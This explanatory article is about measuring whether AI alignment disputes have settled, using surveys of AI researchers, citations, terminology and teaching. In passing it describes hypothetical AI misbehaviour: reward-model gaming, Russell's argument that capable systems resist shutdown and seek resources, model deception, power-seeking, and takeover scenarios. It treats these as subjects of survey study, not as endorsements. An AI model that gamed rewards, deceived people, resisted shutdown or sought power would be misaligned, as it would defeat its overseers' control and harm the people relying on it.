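# Measuring whether disputes in AI alignment research have closed: surveys, citations, terminology and teaching

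## What would it mean for a dispute in alignment research to be closed?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a system can learn something different from what they meant to teach. Alignment researchers look for better ways to state the intended goal, and for ways to notice when training has produced a different one.

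Academics who work on alignment publish in journals and at machine-learning conferences. Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have alignment teams that publish conference papers and post reports on the companies' websites. Independent researchers, many of them funded by grants, do much of their arguing on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers reply in comments and no journal or conference reviews posts before they appear. These groups overlap, and people move between them.

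People in all these groups sometimes declare an argument in the field settled. To check such a claim, an observer needs to know exactly what is supposed to have ended and how to tell from outside whether it has.

### Closure, consensus and truth

Philosophers and sociologists of science call the end of a scientific controversy its closure. Much of their discussion starts from *Scientific Controversies*, a 1987 volume edited by the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan. In *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, a Spanish review of this literature, Vallverdú (2005) credits Engelhardt with the definition that most of the field accepts, that closure is the conclusion, ending or resolution of a controversy. Vallverdú adds that in real cases it is unclear what counts as a conclusion and who has to accept it. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, a chapter of the 1987 volume,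 Beauchamp distinguishes closure, which he treats as an outcome, from the processes that lead to it. He also warns that the ordinary English word covers both controversies that reach a final resolution and those that merely stop without reaching resolution or truth.

The broad sense of closure is the useful one for measurement. In this sense, a dispute over a stated claim closes when a research community stops actively disputing it, for whatever reason. Closure differs from consensus, which is broad agreement on a claim among the members of a defined group. Neither closure nor consensus establishes that the claim is true.

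An early dispute in AI, over neural networks, closed on an answer that did not last. In the late 1950s and the 1960s several groups built early neural networks, systems that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The best known was the perceptron, built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Critics, chiefly Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published mathematical results on the limits of such networks, and the accepted view became that the approach could go no further and that AI researchers had to abandon it. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) treats the end of the dispute separately for Rosenblatt, for the group around the engineer Bernard Widrow and for a group at the research institute SRI. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official verdict resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach with its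 own funding and authorities, and that people working in the area had considerable room to interpret the matter differently. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s, and the official history changed accordingly. Today's large language models are neural networks. An observer looking for a live dispute in 1975 would probably have found very little, but would have been wrong to conclude that the critics were right about the future of neural networks.

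People also sometimes go on disputing a claim that is true. Geologists at first rejected Alfred Wegener's correct claim that the continents move. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the famous disagreements of science.

A public dispute can also continue after experts reach consensus. The philosopher David Harker has written about "created" controversies, such as the one over climate change, in which the overwhelming majority of experts agree but the wider public thinks they are evenly divided. A dispute can also close without consensus if everyone involved gets tired of arguing.

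### How controversies end

Ernan McMullin, another contributor to the 1987 volume, sorted the endings of disputes by their cause. He calls an ending resolution when evidence and reasoning decide the matter, closure when something outside the science decides it, such as a new law, and abandonment when the participants lose interest or die. His use of "closure" is narrower than the one adopted above. Beauchamp's scheme has five types, and Vallverdú, who summarises both schemes, finds McMullin's useful mainly as an introduction. Beauchamp's five types are easier to tell apart when applied to a single alignment claim.

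Companies often train a chat model with the help of a reward model, which predicts how highly a human rater would score an answer. Suppose researchers disagree about whether a chat model trained this way for long enough will learn to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but that people, on inspection, do not want. The dispute could end in any of the following hypothetical ways.

In Beauchamp's *sound argument closure*, an argument or a body of evidence settles the question. For example, several teams might train chat models against reward models, ask people to judge the results, and find each time that the reward model's score keeps rising after human ratings have begun to fall. The dispute would close in this sense if the doubters repeated the experiment, got the same result and stopped objecting.

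In *consensus closure*, the parties stop arguing because they accept some results as good enough, although no single argument is decisive. The experiments may be few and a little ambiguous, but most people in the field come to find the claim plausible and plan their work around it.

*Procedural closure* comes about when people follow steps that somebody laid down beforehand for ending the dispute. The teams agree on a benchmark and a pass mark, run the test once, and treat the result as the answer. (Whether everyone accepts the procedure is another matter. Vallverdú cites the philosopher Ronald Giere for the point that a controversy can outlive agreement on official procedures.)

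*Negotiation closure* happens when the parties to a dispute agree on a compromise without changing their views. For example, two companies, one of which relies heavily on reward models, might write a joint statement that the problem "may occur under some training conditions" because both can accept that wording.

In the last type, *natural death*, companies move to a different training method, researchers follow them to newer problems, and nobody finds out whether the claim was right.

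The number of papers attacking the claim each year falls towards zero in all five histories, so you cannot tell a decisive experiment from a change of fashion by that count alone. Other measurements would separate some of the cases. After a sound argument, a survey should find former doubters who now accept the claim, whereas after a natural death it might find people holding whatever view they held when they last thought about it. Consensus and procedure would be harder to distinguish with a survey, since both can leave people giving the same answer. To tell which one occurred, someone has to read how the agreement came about.

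The sociologist Allan Mazur, in Vallverdú's account, regards a public scientific controversy as closed once the authorities have taken a policy position, whether or not scientists have resolved the underlying question. Wiebe Bijker, who studies the history of technology, describes controversies that end because the participants redefine the problem. Vallverdú adds mimetic closure, in which one body adopts another's finding without checking it. In his example, the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, and the authorities in Sweden and Finland prepared to follow within 72 hours, with no tests of their own. Something similar could easily happen in alignment research if many papers cited one company's result that few outsiders could reproduce, since repeating the finding would add no evidence for it.

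Scholars disagree about whether sound argument closure ever occurs in a pure form. Vallverdú reports a classification by Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, who place Engelhardt and Caplan among the positivists, who separate the scientific part of a dispute from the social part and expect a decisive scientific argument to end the scientific part. Constructivist sociologists such as Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch deny that anyone can separate the two. The positivist label looks a little too strong, because Engelhardt and Caplan (1987) held in their *Preface* that more than the pursuit of knowledge shapes scientific controversies generally, even the one over continental drift. Another chapter of their volume, *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, applies Beauchamp's types to the Soviet Union and concludes that history and politics prevent anyone from finding one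 best method of closure for all places and issues.

Measuring closure does not require settling that argument, which is one reason to define the term without reference to causes. With such a definition, evidence that a dispute has closed is weak evidence about why it closed, and even weaker evidence about whether the accepted answer is correct.

### Four kinds of indicator and what each needs

Nobody can observe closure directly, so researchers rely on indicators, which are measurable things they take as signs of it. Four kinds matter for alignment research, drawn from surveys, citations, terminology and teaching.

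- Stated opinion is what people answer when a survey asks whether they accept a claim.
- Citation structure is the pattern of which papers cite which. Two camps that mostly cite their own side look different, on a map of citations, from a single community. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, refer to earlier work that linked growing consensus with a falling number of separate communities in citation networks.
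- Wording covers the phrases that authors use about a claim. Kedrick and colleagues counted words such as "agree" and "support" in physics abstracts. Lamers and colleagues looked for the opposite, and they included sentences in which an author takes no side and merely reports that a controversy continues.
- Teaching is what textbooks and course syllabuses present to newcomers, and whether they present it as established or as one position among several.

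Surveys, citations, terminology and teaching each have their own weaknesses as measures of whether a dispute has closed. A result from any of them means little without an exact claim, a defined population, a starting value and a repeated measurement.

Vallverdú's main case study, the artificial sweetener saccharin, shows why the claim in dispute must be exact. Chemists argued for about a century over whether saccharin was harmful. Saccharin from the original manufacturing process could contain up to 31 impurities, and saccharin from a later process up to 23. When the argument turned to cancer, some researchers blamed one of the impurities, but many experimenters had not recorded which process their sample came from. "Saccharin causes cancer" therefore stood for at least two claims, and a study could provide evidence about one but not the other. Many phrases in alignment research are ambiguous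 in the same way. "Models deceive their users" might mean that a model has produced a false statement in a test designed to tempt it, that models on sale today do so regularly, or that they do so in pursuit of some goal. A survey respondent can accept one of these claims and reject another.

The population matters because a dispute can end in one group and continue in another. Olazaran needed three accounts of how the perceptron controversy closed, for three groups who had all been working on neural networks. In alignment research, an observer might find that researchers who publish at conferences have stopped arguing about a claim while writers on the Alignment Forum still argue about it every month. Both findings could be right, so a statement that the field has settled the dispute is unclear unless it specifies who counts as the field.

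Measuring closure requires a starting value as well as a current one. Suppose 85% of a defined group accept a claim today. If the figure was 50% five years ago, the dispute has been narrowing. If it was 85% then too, there may never have been much of a dispute to close, and if it was 95%, one may be opening. McMullin's test for whether a controversy exists is that substantial parts of the scientific community must see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. He also insists that a controversy is a historical event, with a place and a date. To show closure, an observer must first show that disagreement over the claim once met this test.

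The last requirement is to repeat the measurement, with the same claim, population and method. One later reading can show a change, but it takes more to see whether the change lasts, which can take decades, as it did with saccharin. European governments banned it, allowed it during the First World War when sugar ran short, banned it again between the wars and allowed it once more in the Second. Somebody who took one reading in 1943 and another in 1950 could have concluded that the dispute had closed, but American regulators reopened the question of saccharin's safety in 1977, and Vallverdú dates the end of the disputes to 2000.

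### Existence claims and severity claims

"The alignment dispute" does not meet the requirement of an exact claim. Vallverdú argues that a scientific controversy is usually a field of related controversies, which grow at different rates and end in different ways. This description fits alignment well. The most important division is between two sorts of claim.

An existence claim is that a problem occurs at all. In the reward model example, it would be that training sometimes produces answers that score well but that people do not want. A severity claim is that the problem will have grave consequences in more capable systems, for instance that the same flaw would lead a system far more capable than its overseers to cause serious harm before anyone could correct it.

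One clean, repeatable demonstration is enough to establish an existence claim, at least for the set-up it used. A severity claim, by contrast, is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. It depends on how often the problem will occur, how much damage each occurrence will do, and whether countermeasures will improve at the same time. Philosophers of biology are familiar with disputes in which everyone agrees that a process happens but disagrees about how much it matters. Such disputes rarely end with one side entirely right, and more often settle somewhere in the middle. So sound argument could close the dispute over an existence claim while the dispute over the matching severity claim stayed open for years, or closed only by consensus or procedure.

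The second claim also does not follow from the first. A researcher can agree that reward models have exploitable flaws and think that ordinary engineering will deal with them. Another can doubt a particular demonstration because the test was artificial and still worry a great deal about future systems.

A measurement that mixes the two claims can be badly misleading. Surveys have often asked AI researchers how important the problem is, which depends on both claims. One question presents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about badly specified objectives. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of a group accept the existence claim and 40% accept the severity claim, and that a survey asks them only whether alignment is "a real problem". If half of them take this to be about existence and half about severity, regardless of what they believe, then 65% would answer yes (0.5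 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%).

Suppose that some years later, after newspapers have reported several odd failures, 80% of respondents interpret the same wording as the existence claim. If 90% still accept that claim and 40% still accept the severity claim, measured support becomes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. That is fifteen points higher than before, although nobody has changed their mind. The survey can also miss real changes in opinion. If acceptance of the existence claim rose to 100%, acceptance of the severity claim fell to 30%, and respondents still divided evenly between the two meanings, the survey would return 65% again, although opinion on each claim had moved by ten points. A survey that asked about each claim separately, with a starting value for each, would have detected both changes.

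## What do repeated surveys of AI researchers show?

Among surveys of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI comes closest to meeting those requirements. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it four times since 2016 with almost identical questions. It surveys AI researchers in general rather than alignment specialists, so the results show what the wider field thinks of arguments about alignment. They are good evidence of what those researchers believed on a particular date, but weaker evidence that any dispute among them is ending.

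### Who answers, and what they see

For each survey wave, AI Impacts lists the researchers who published in the previous year at certain leading machine-learning venues and emails everyone it can reach. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. The 2023 team found addresses for 20,066 researchers, 92% of its list (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It tested paid and unpaid invitations on about a thousand people each, then offered everyone $50. About 15% of those with a working address replied.

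AI Impacts collected responses to the latest wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

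| Wave | Answers collected | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 72% |

HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The figures for the 2024 wave come from Portfolio. For 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059 rather than 2060, so the published value for a single wave can differ slightly between reports.

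AI Impacts writes to whoever published in the previous year, so each wave reaches a new set of people. The share who want more safety research rose from 49% to 68%. Researchers may have changed their minds, or newcomers with different views may have joined the conferences while older authors stopped publishing there. Telling these apart would require surveying the same people twice.

No respondent answers every question. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods that software randomly chooses which questions each respondent sees, so most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. In 2023, for instance, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, but asked each person about only four. A random subset gives an unbiased picture of all the respondents, but with more noise.

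The team also randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of the same question to see whether the wording affects their answers. Half the respondents name the year by which an event will have a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it will have happened by a given year. Three random groups each receive a different version of the question about human extinction. Wording changes some answers a great deal, and critics dispute how well the people who reply represent those who do not.

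### Russell's argument

The survey question closest to an alignment dispute is based on a passage by Stuart Russell. He assumes that people will struggle to write down human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and gain resources, because both help it complete its task. He adds that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

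Suppose engineers tell a city's traffic-light system to minimise the average car journey time, and the objective leaves out how long pedestrians wait. If the system can save drivers a tenth of a second by making pedestrians wait another ten minutes, it will. Russell's summary is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

AI Impacts then asks respondents to rate the problem in three ways. About 1,300 people answered each question in 2023, and their answers, from lowest to highest, were as follows.

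| Question | Lowest | Low | Middle | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem, 5% | Not important, 9% | Moderately important, 32% | Very important, 41% | Among the most important in the field, 13% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier, 3% | Easier, 10% | As hard, 30% | Harder, 36% | Much harder, 21% |
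| How valuable is it to work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less, 8% | Less, 22% | As valuable, 39% | More, 22% | Much more, 9% |

Most respondents (86%) called the problem at least moderately important, but they were split on the value of working on it now. Of those surveyed, 31% said this was more valuable than working on other problems, 30% said it was less valuable and 39% saw no difference. These answers are compatible, because a person can think a problem is serious and also think that useful work on it has to wait for more capable systems. Someone who read only the importance ratings would overestimate how far the field agrees about what to do.

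Only the answer "not a real problem" denies the existence claim outright, and 5% of respondents gave it. The other 95% did not necessarily accept everything in the passage, because the survey allowed only one answer. A respondent could agree that people specify objectives badly but see no reason why a machine should want to stay switched on.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 did. The 2023 answers followed the same pattern as those of 2022. The change therefore happened between 2016 and 2022, but the exact timing is unknown.

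Portfolio gives no figures on Russell's question for December 2024, but it reports on a list of worrying scenarios, two of which cover similar ground. In its results, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals warranted substantial or extreme concern, 43% thought so about a catastrophe caused by such a system, and 83% about the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues, who asked about the same scenarios in 2023, acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. These answers therefore mix whether a problem exists with how severe it is, even more than the ratings of Russell's argument do.

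### Safety research, extinction and power

AI Impacts also asks whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. It defines this research as work that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and has since risen to 72%.

The early rise is too large to be chance. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. That comes to 3.9 percentage points in 2016, when 167 people answered this question, and 2.9 points in 2022, when 263 did. The standard error of the difference is then about 4.8 points, and the observed difference of 19 points is four times that. The step from 68% to 70% is smaller than its own standard error of about 3 points, so there may have been no change at all. (This arithmetic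 covers only the luck of the draw among people who reply.)

The question is about priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", so its baseline can change between surveys. If society did more safety research in 2024 than in 2016, a person who said "more" in both years was asking for a higher absolute level the second time. Answers could therefore stay the same even if respondents had changed their minds in either direction.

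AI Impacts asks all respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question of people who had published at the same two conferences and got a median of 2%. Although the AI Impacts median did not change between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

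In a separate question, respondents directly estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5%. It was also 5% when the question was limited to the next hundred years, and 10% when the question named human inability to control AI systems as the cause. In December 2024 the median for the general version was 10%, according to Portfolio.

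AI researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% or 10% and then jump. In 2023, taking the three versions together, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did. That difference of four or five points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. An indicator based on these medians should also include the share of respondents above a fixed threshold.

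In 2023 AI Impacts added a question to its survey, asking how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait. The median answer was an even chance or higher for every trait except "take actions to attain power".

This result bears on Russell's second assumption, that capable systems will try to gain resources. The question is about "at least some" systems, so a single power-seeking system would make the claim true, but the median respondent still thought it less likely than not. A respondent could accept Russell's argument, which is about any sufficiently capable system, while doubting that anyone will have built one by 2043. Opinion was also far from uniform, with no more than 55% of respondents choosing "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any of the eleven traits. AI Impacts had not asked the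 question in 2022, so the 2023 answers can only serve as a baseline.

### How to tell whether opinions are converging

If a dispute is closing by agreement, people's answers should move closer together. Most of the numbers above describe the middle of the answers, which can move or stay still whether or not the answers converge.

In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the general version of the extinction question was 5%, but the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the median alone doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports this range and compares the survey answers with those of 241 language models asked the same question.

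According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers in a December 2024 survey put the probability of extinction at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher, with a median of 10%. The survey's date and median match the AI Impacts wave. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He has a point about the probability of extinction, but 72% agreement about safety research is hard to reconcile with so broad a claim. The quartiles also don't show whether opinion is converging, which would require the same quartiles from an earlier wave.

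The HLMI dates need even more care because they can hide disagreement among respondents. The team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, showing the probability that HLMI will exist by each year, and then averages the curves. The date in the table is the year when the average curve passes 50%. Respondents split between expecting HLMI in 2030 and in 2080 could produce the same date as a group who all expected it around the middle of the century.

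Grace and colleagues plot the average curve with a 95% confidence band, which is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. They warn in the caption that the band narrowed because the sample grew, and that this is not a sign of growing agreement.

A confidence interval describes how precisely a survey has estimated an average. For a mean, its width is proportional to the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. In 2022, 149 people answered the general extinction question, and in 2023, 1,321 did. The standard deviation in 2023 was 23 percentage points. If it had also been 23 in 2022, the 95% interval would have narrowed from about 3.7 points either side of the mean in 2022 to 1.2 points in 2023, a third of its earlier width, even though people disagreed just as much in both years.

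To measure agreement itself, we need a number that depends on how the answers are spread over the options, whatever the sample size. One candidate is normalised entropy. If a question has *k* options and the shares of respondents choosing them are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm and an option that nobody chose contributes zero. If everyone picks the same option, *H* is 0. If respondents divide evenly among all the options, *H* is 1. Convergence on a claim should make *H* fall from one wave to the next.

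We can calculate it for a question for which Grace and colleagues print the full answers from two waves. They asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research.

| Answer | 2022 share | −*p* ln *p* | 2023 share | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 0.243 | 11% | 0.243 |
| To a large extent | 48% | 0.352 | 44% | 0.361 |
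| Somewhat | 25% | 0.347 | 29% | 0.359 |
| Not much | 14% | 0.275 | 15% | 0.285 |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 0.105 | 2% | 0.078 |
| Total | 101% | 1.322 | 101% | 1.326 |

With five options, ln *k* is 1.609, and dividing by it gives 0.82 for both 2022 and 2023. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, but scaling them back to 100% changes neither result. Respondents did not converge on this question over that year, which began before the launch of ChatGPT and ended after governments had started to discuss regulating AI.

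They also did not say that the concerns were well founded. In both years, a majority attributed the concerns to misunderstanding at least "to a large extent", and a majority also gave advanced AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. If so, the question does not directly address any dispute among researchers, and it is useful here mainly because results exist for two waves.

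Entropy ignores the order of the answer options. *H* is 0.43 if half the respondents say "almost entirely" and half say "to a large extent", and also if half say "almost entirely" and half say "hardly at all", though the first group nearly agrees and the second is split into two opposed camps. The standard deviation of the answers, with the options scored from 1 to 5, is larger in the second case. For the misunderstanding question, it was 0.96 in 2022 and 0.94 in 2023, so the conclusion stands.

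*H* also depends on how finely the answer options divide opinion. For Russell's argument in 2023, *H* is 0.85 for importance, 0.87 for difficulty and 0.90 for the value of working on it today, so the three look about equally contested. Merging the importance answers into "important" and "not important" lowers *H* to 0.58, while merging the value answers into "more", "the same" and "less" raises it to 0.99, near its maximum. A value of *H* is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another value for the same question with the same options.

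One such comparison extends to the latest wave. AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In 2023, 35% wanted slower progress, 27% wanted the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress. Portfolio reports 34%, 29% and 34% for December 2024. *H* for the three groups is 0.99 in 2023 and 1.00 in 2024, after scaling up the 2024 shares, which add to only 97%. The only visible change is in the share who wanted "much slower" progress, which rose from 5% to 9%. The question is about policy, not whether alignment problems exist, but it shows a disagreement that barely changed while the expected date of HLMI moved five years closer.

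### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers decide whether to keep arguing partly based on what everyone else seems to think. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, where much of the research on language-processing systems appears. They asked respondents for their own opinions and for predictions of how their colleagues would answer.

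Grace and colleagues cite a result in which 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is a weak claim about severity, since agreeing only requires finding such a catastrophe plausible.

The predictions also make it possible to measure how far the community misjudges its own opinion, by subtracting the share of respondents who agreed from the average share they expected to agree. Suppose the average prediction had been 10%, an invented figure. Many of the 36% who agreed would then have believed that they were nearly alone. They might well keep quiet, reviewers might treat their view as eccentric, and fewer papers would defend it. The dispute would look closed to an outsider although more than a third of the field still held the minority view, and publishing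 the survey could quickly reopen it.

Researchers could also underestimate how much they agree. If 90% of a group accepted a claim but predicted that only half their colleagues did, they would keep writing papers to persuade colleagues who mostly already agreed. By the definition used here, the question would still be open, because active dispute would continue even though opinion had settled. David Harker's created controversies have the same structure, except that here the experts would be misjudging each other.

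If respondents' predictions match the survey answers, closure is likely to be more stable, because a count of opinions alone cannot upset it. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5%. If they differed from the people who did not reply, respondents might have judged the whole community correctly and still missed the survey result by a wide margin.

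### Twenty-one months in a drawer

The answers that AI Impacts published in September 2026 were about 21 months old. The delay was shorter for the October 2023 wave, which had a preprint in January 2024, though the journal version did not come out until October 2025.

In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for recent surveys, because the ones he knew of were a few years old. Grace replied two days later that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon. In October 2025 her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". In April 2026 a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cited 2047 as the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance. By then AI Impacts had for well over a year held survey answers that put that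 date at 2042.

Old survey answers are still good for some purposes. Portfolio used them to show that researchers were already worried before the public warnings of autumn 2026, and an earlier date helps that claim. Answers published late also work as a baseline, as long as readers know when the team collected them. But it is a problem to use them as evidence of what researchers think now.

The 21 months between the latest survey and publication matter more if opinion is changing quickly. The expected date of HLMI came forward by five years between October 2023 and December 2024. At that pace, it would have come forward by another seven and a half years by publication, to about 2034. At the 2016 to 2022 pace of one year over six years, it would still have been 2042. Nothing in the survey favours either pace. The share of researchers who want more safety research moved by only two points in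 each of the last two intervals between surveys, so the delay probably matters much less for that figure.

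## What do surveys of alignment specialists show?

People who work on alignment have answered a few surveys since 2020, all smaller than those run by AI Impacts. The respondents agree that AI is dangerous but disagree widely about how dangerous it is and why.

### Better informed, less independent

An AI researcher who rates Russell's argument in an AI Impacts survey may never have seen it before. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 replies. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind Russell's second assumption, that systems with very different goals will share subgoals such as staying switched on. For "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems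 more capable than themselves, the figure was 58%. Someone who doesn't know an argument can't tell us much about whether it is sound, so specialists' opinions should count for more on these questions.

It is less clear whether knowledge makes specialists worried. In Field's data, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation.

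Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that did not mention catastrophic risk, and measured their opinions before and after. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant effect of any text. Only 87 people got past this stage and the reading took less than five minutes, so he could have missed a modest effect. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument.

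One argument against relying on specialists is that people usually go into alignment because they already think the problem is real, and most who think otherwise work on something else. Specialists also tend to read the same posts and work for the same few organisations. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) summarise comments in which alignment researchers called their own community small, insular and too much influenced by a few thought leaders.

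Shared sources make a group's agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose *n* people make estimates that are equally noisy, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ* because both rely on the same arguments. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 75 people and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented value, since nobody has measured it), that is about nine. A thousand such people would be worth about ten. None of this matters if the aim is only to find out what specialists think, because then each of the 75 counts in full.

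### What most specialists accept

Berg and his co-authors work at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In spring 2024 they recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through a post on LessWrong, and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent. Respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and small non-profits. Most were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

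On a five-point scale, respondents generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and most disagreed that alignment research and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive. The clearest agreement was about strategy and the state of the field, and Berg and colleagues did not highlight any result on whether a particular alignment problem exists.

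They then asked respondents to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer. Respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured. They knew that testing models for dangerous behaviour and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, were popular and that more theoretical work was not. They did worse on three other questions:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that their colleagues did.
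- Most thought that alignment and capabilities research were compatible, but they expected the community to say the opposite.
- They were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they supposed others were.

Berg and colleagues compare this to the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their view. But the respondents made the opposite mistake of thinking their own view was unusual, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. One possible reason is that researchers can see what their colleagues work on from papers and job adverts, but learn what they expect mainly from those who write about it. People who expect AGI soon may be overrepresented among those writers because they have more reason to write.

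A specialist who says that everyone in the field now accepts some claim is predicting what other researchers think. AE Studio's respondents predicted their colleagues' opinions badly on three questions that alignment researchers often discuss, which is a good reason to count opinions before concluding that an argument is settled.

### What divides them

Specialists disagree a great deal about how likely a catastrophe is. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that each of two problems would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for humanity doing too little technical safety research,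 and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

Answers varied a lot by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the five respondents who named MIRI averaged 80%, and those at OpenAI averaged about 21%. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a claim much like his question about too little research. Of the 19 respondents he could use to check this, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%.

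In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, was about 10%. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

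Clarke and his co-authors mainly wanted to know what people thought would go wrong. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and later fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
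- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

There was also an option for any other scenario. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". But 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The similar medians therefore did not come from people who had no idea and gave every scenario about the same probability.

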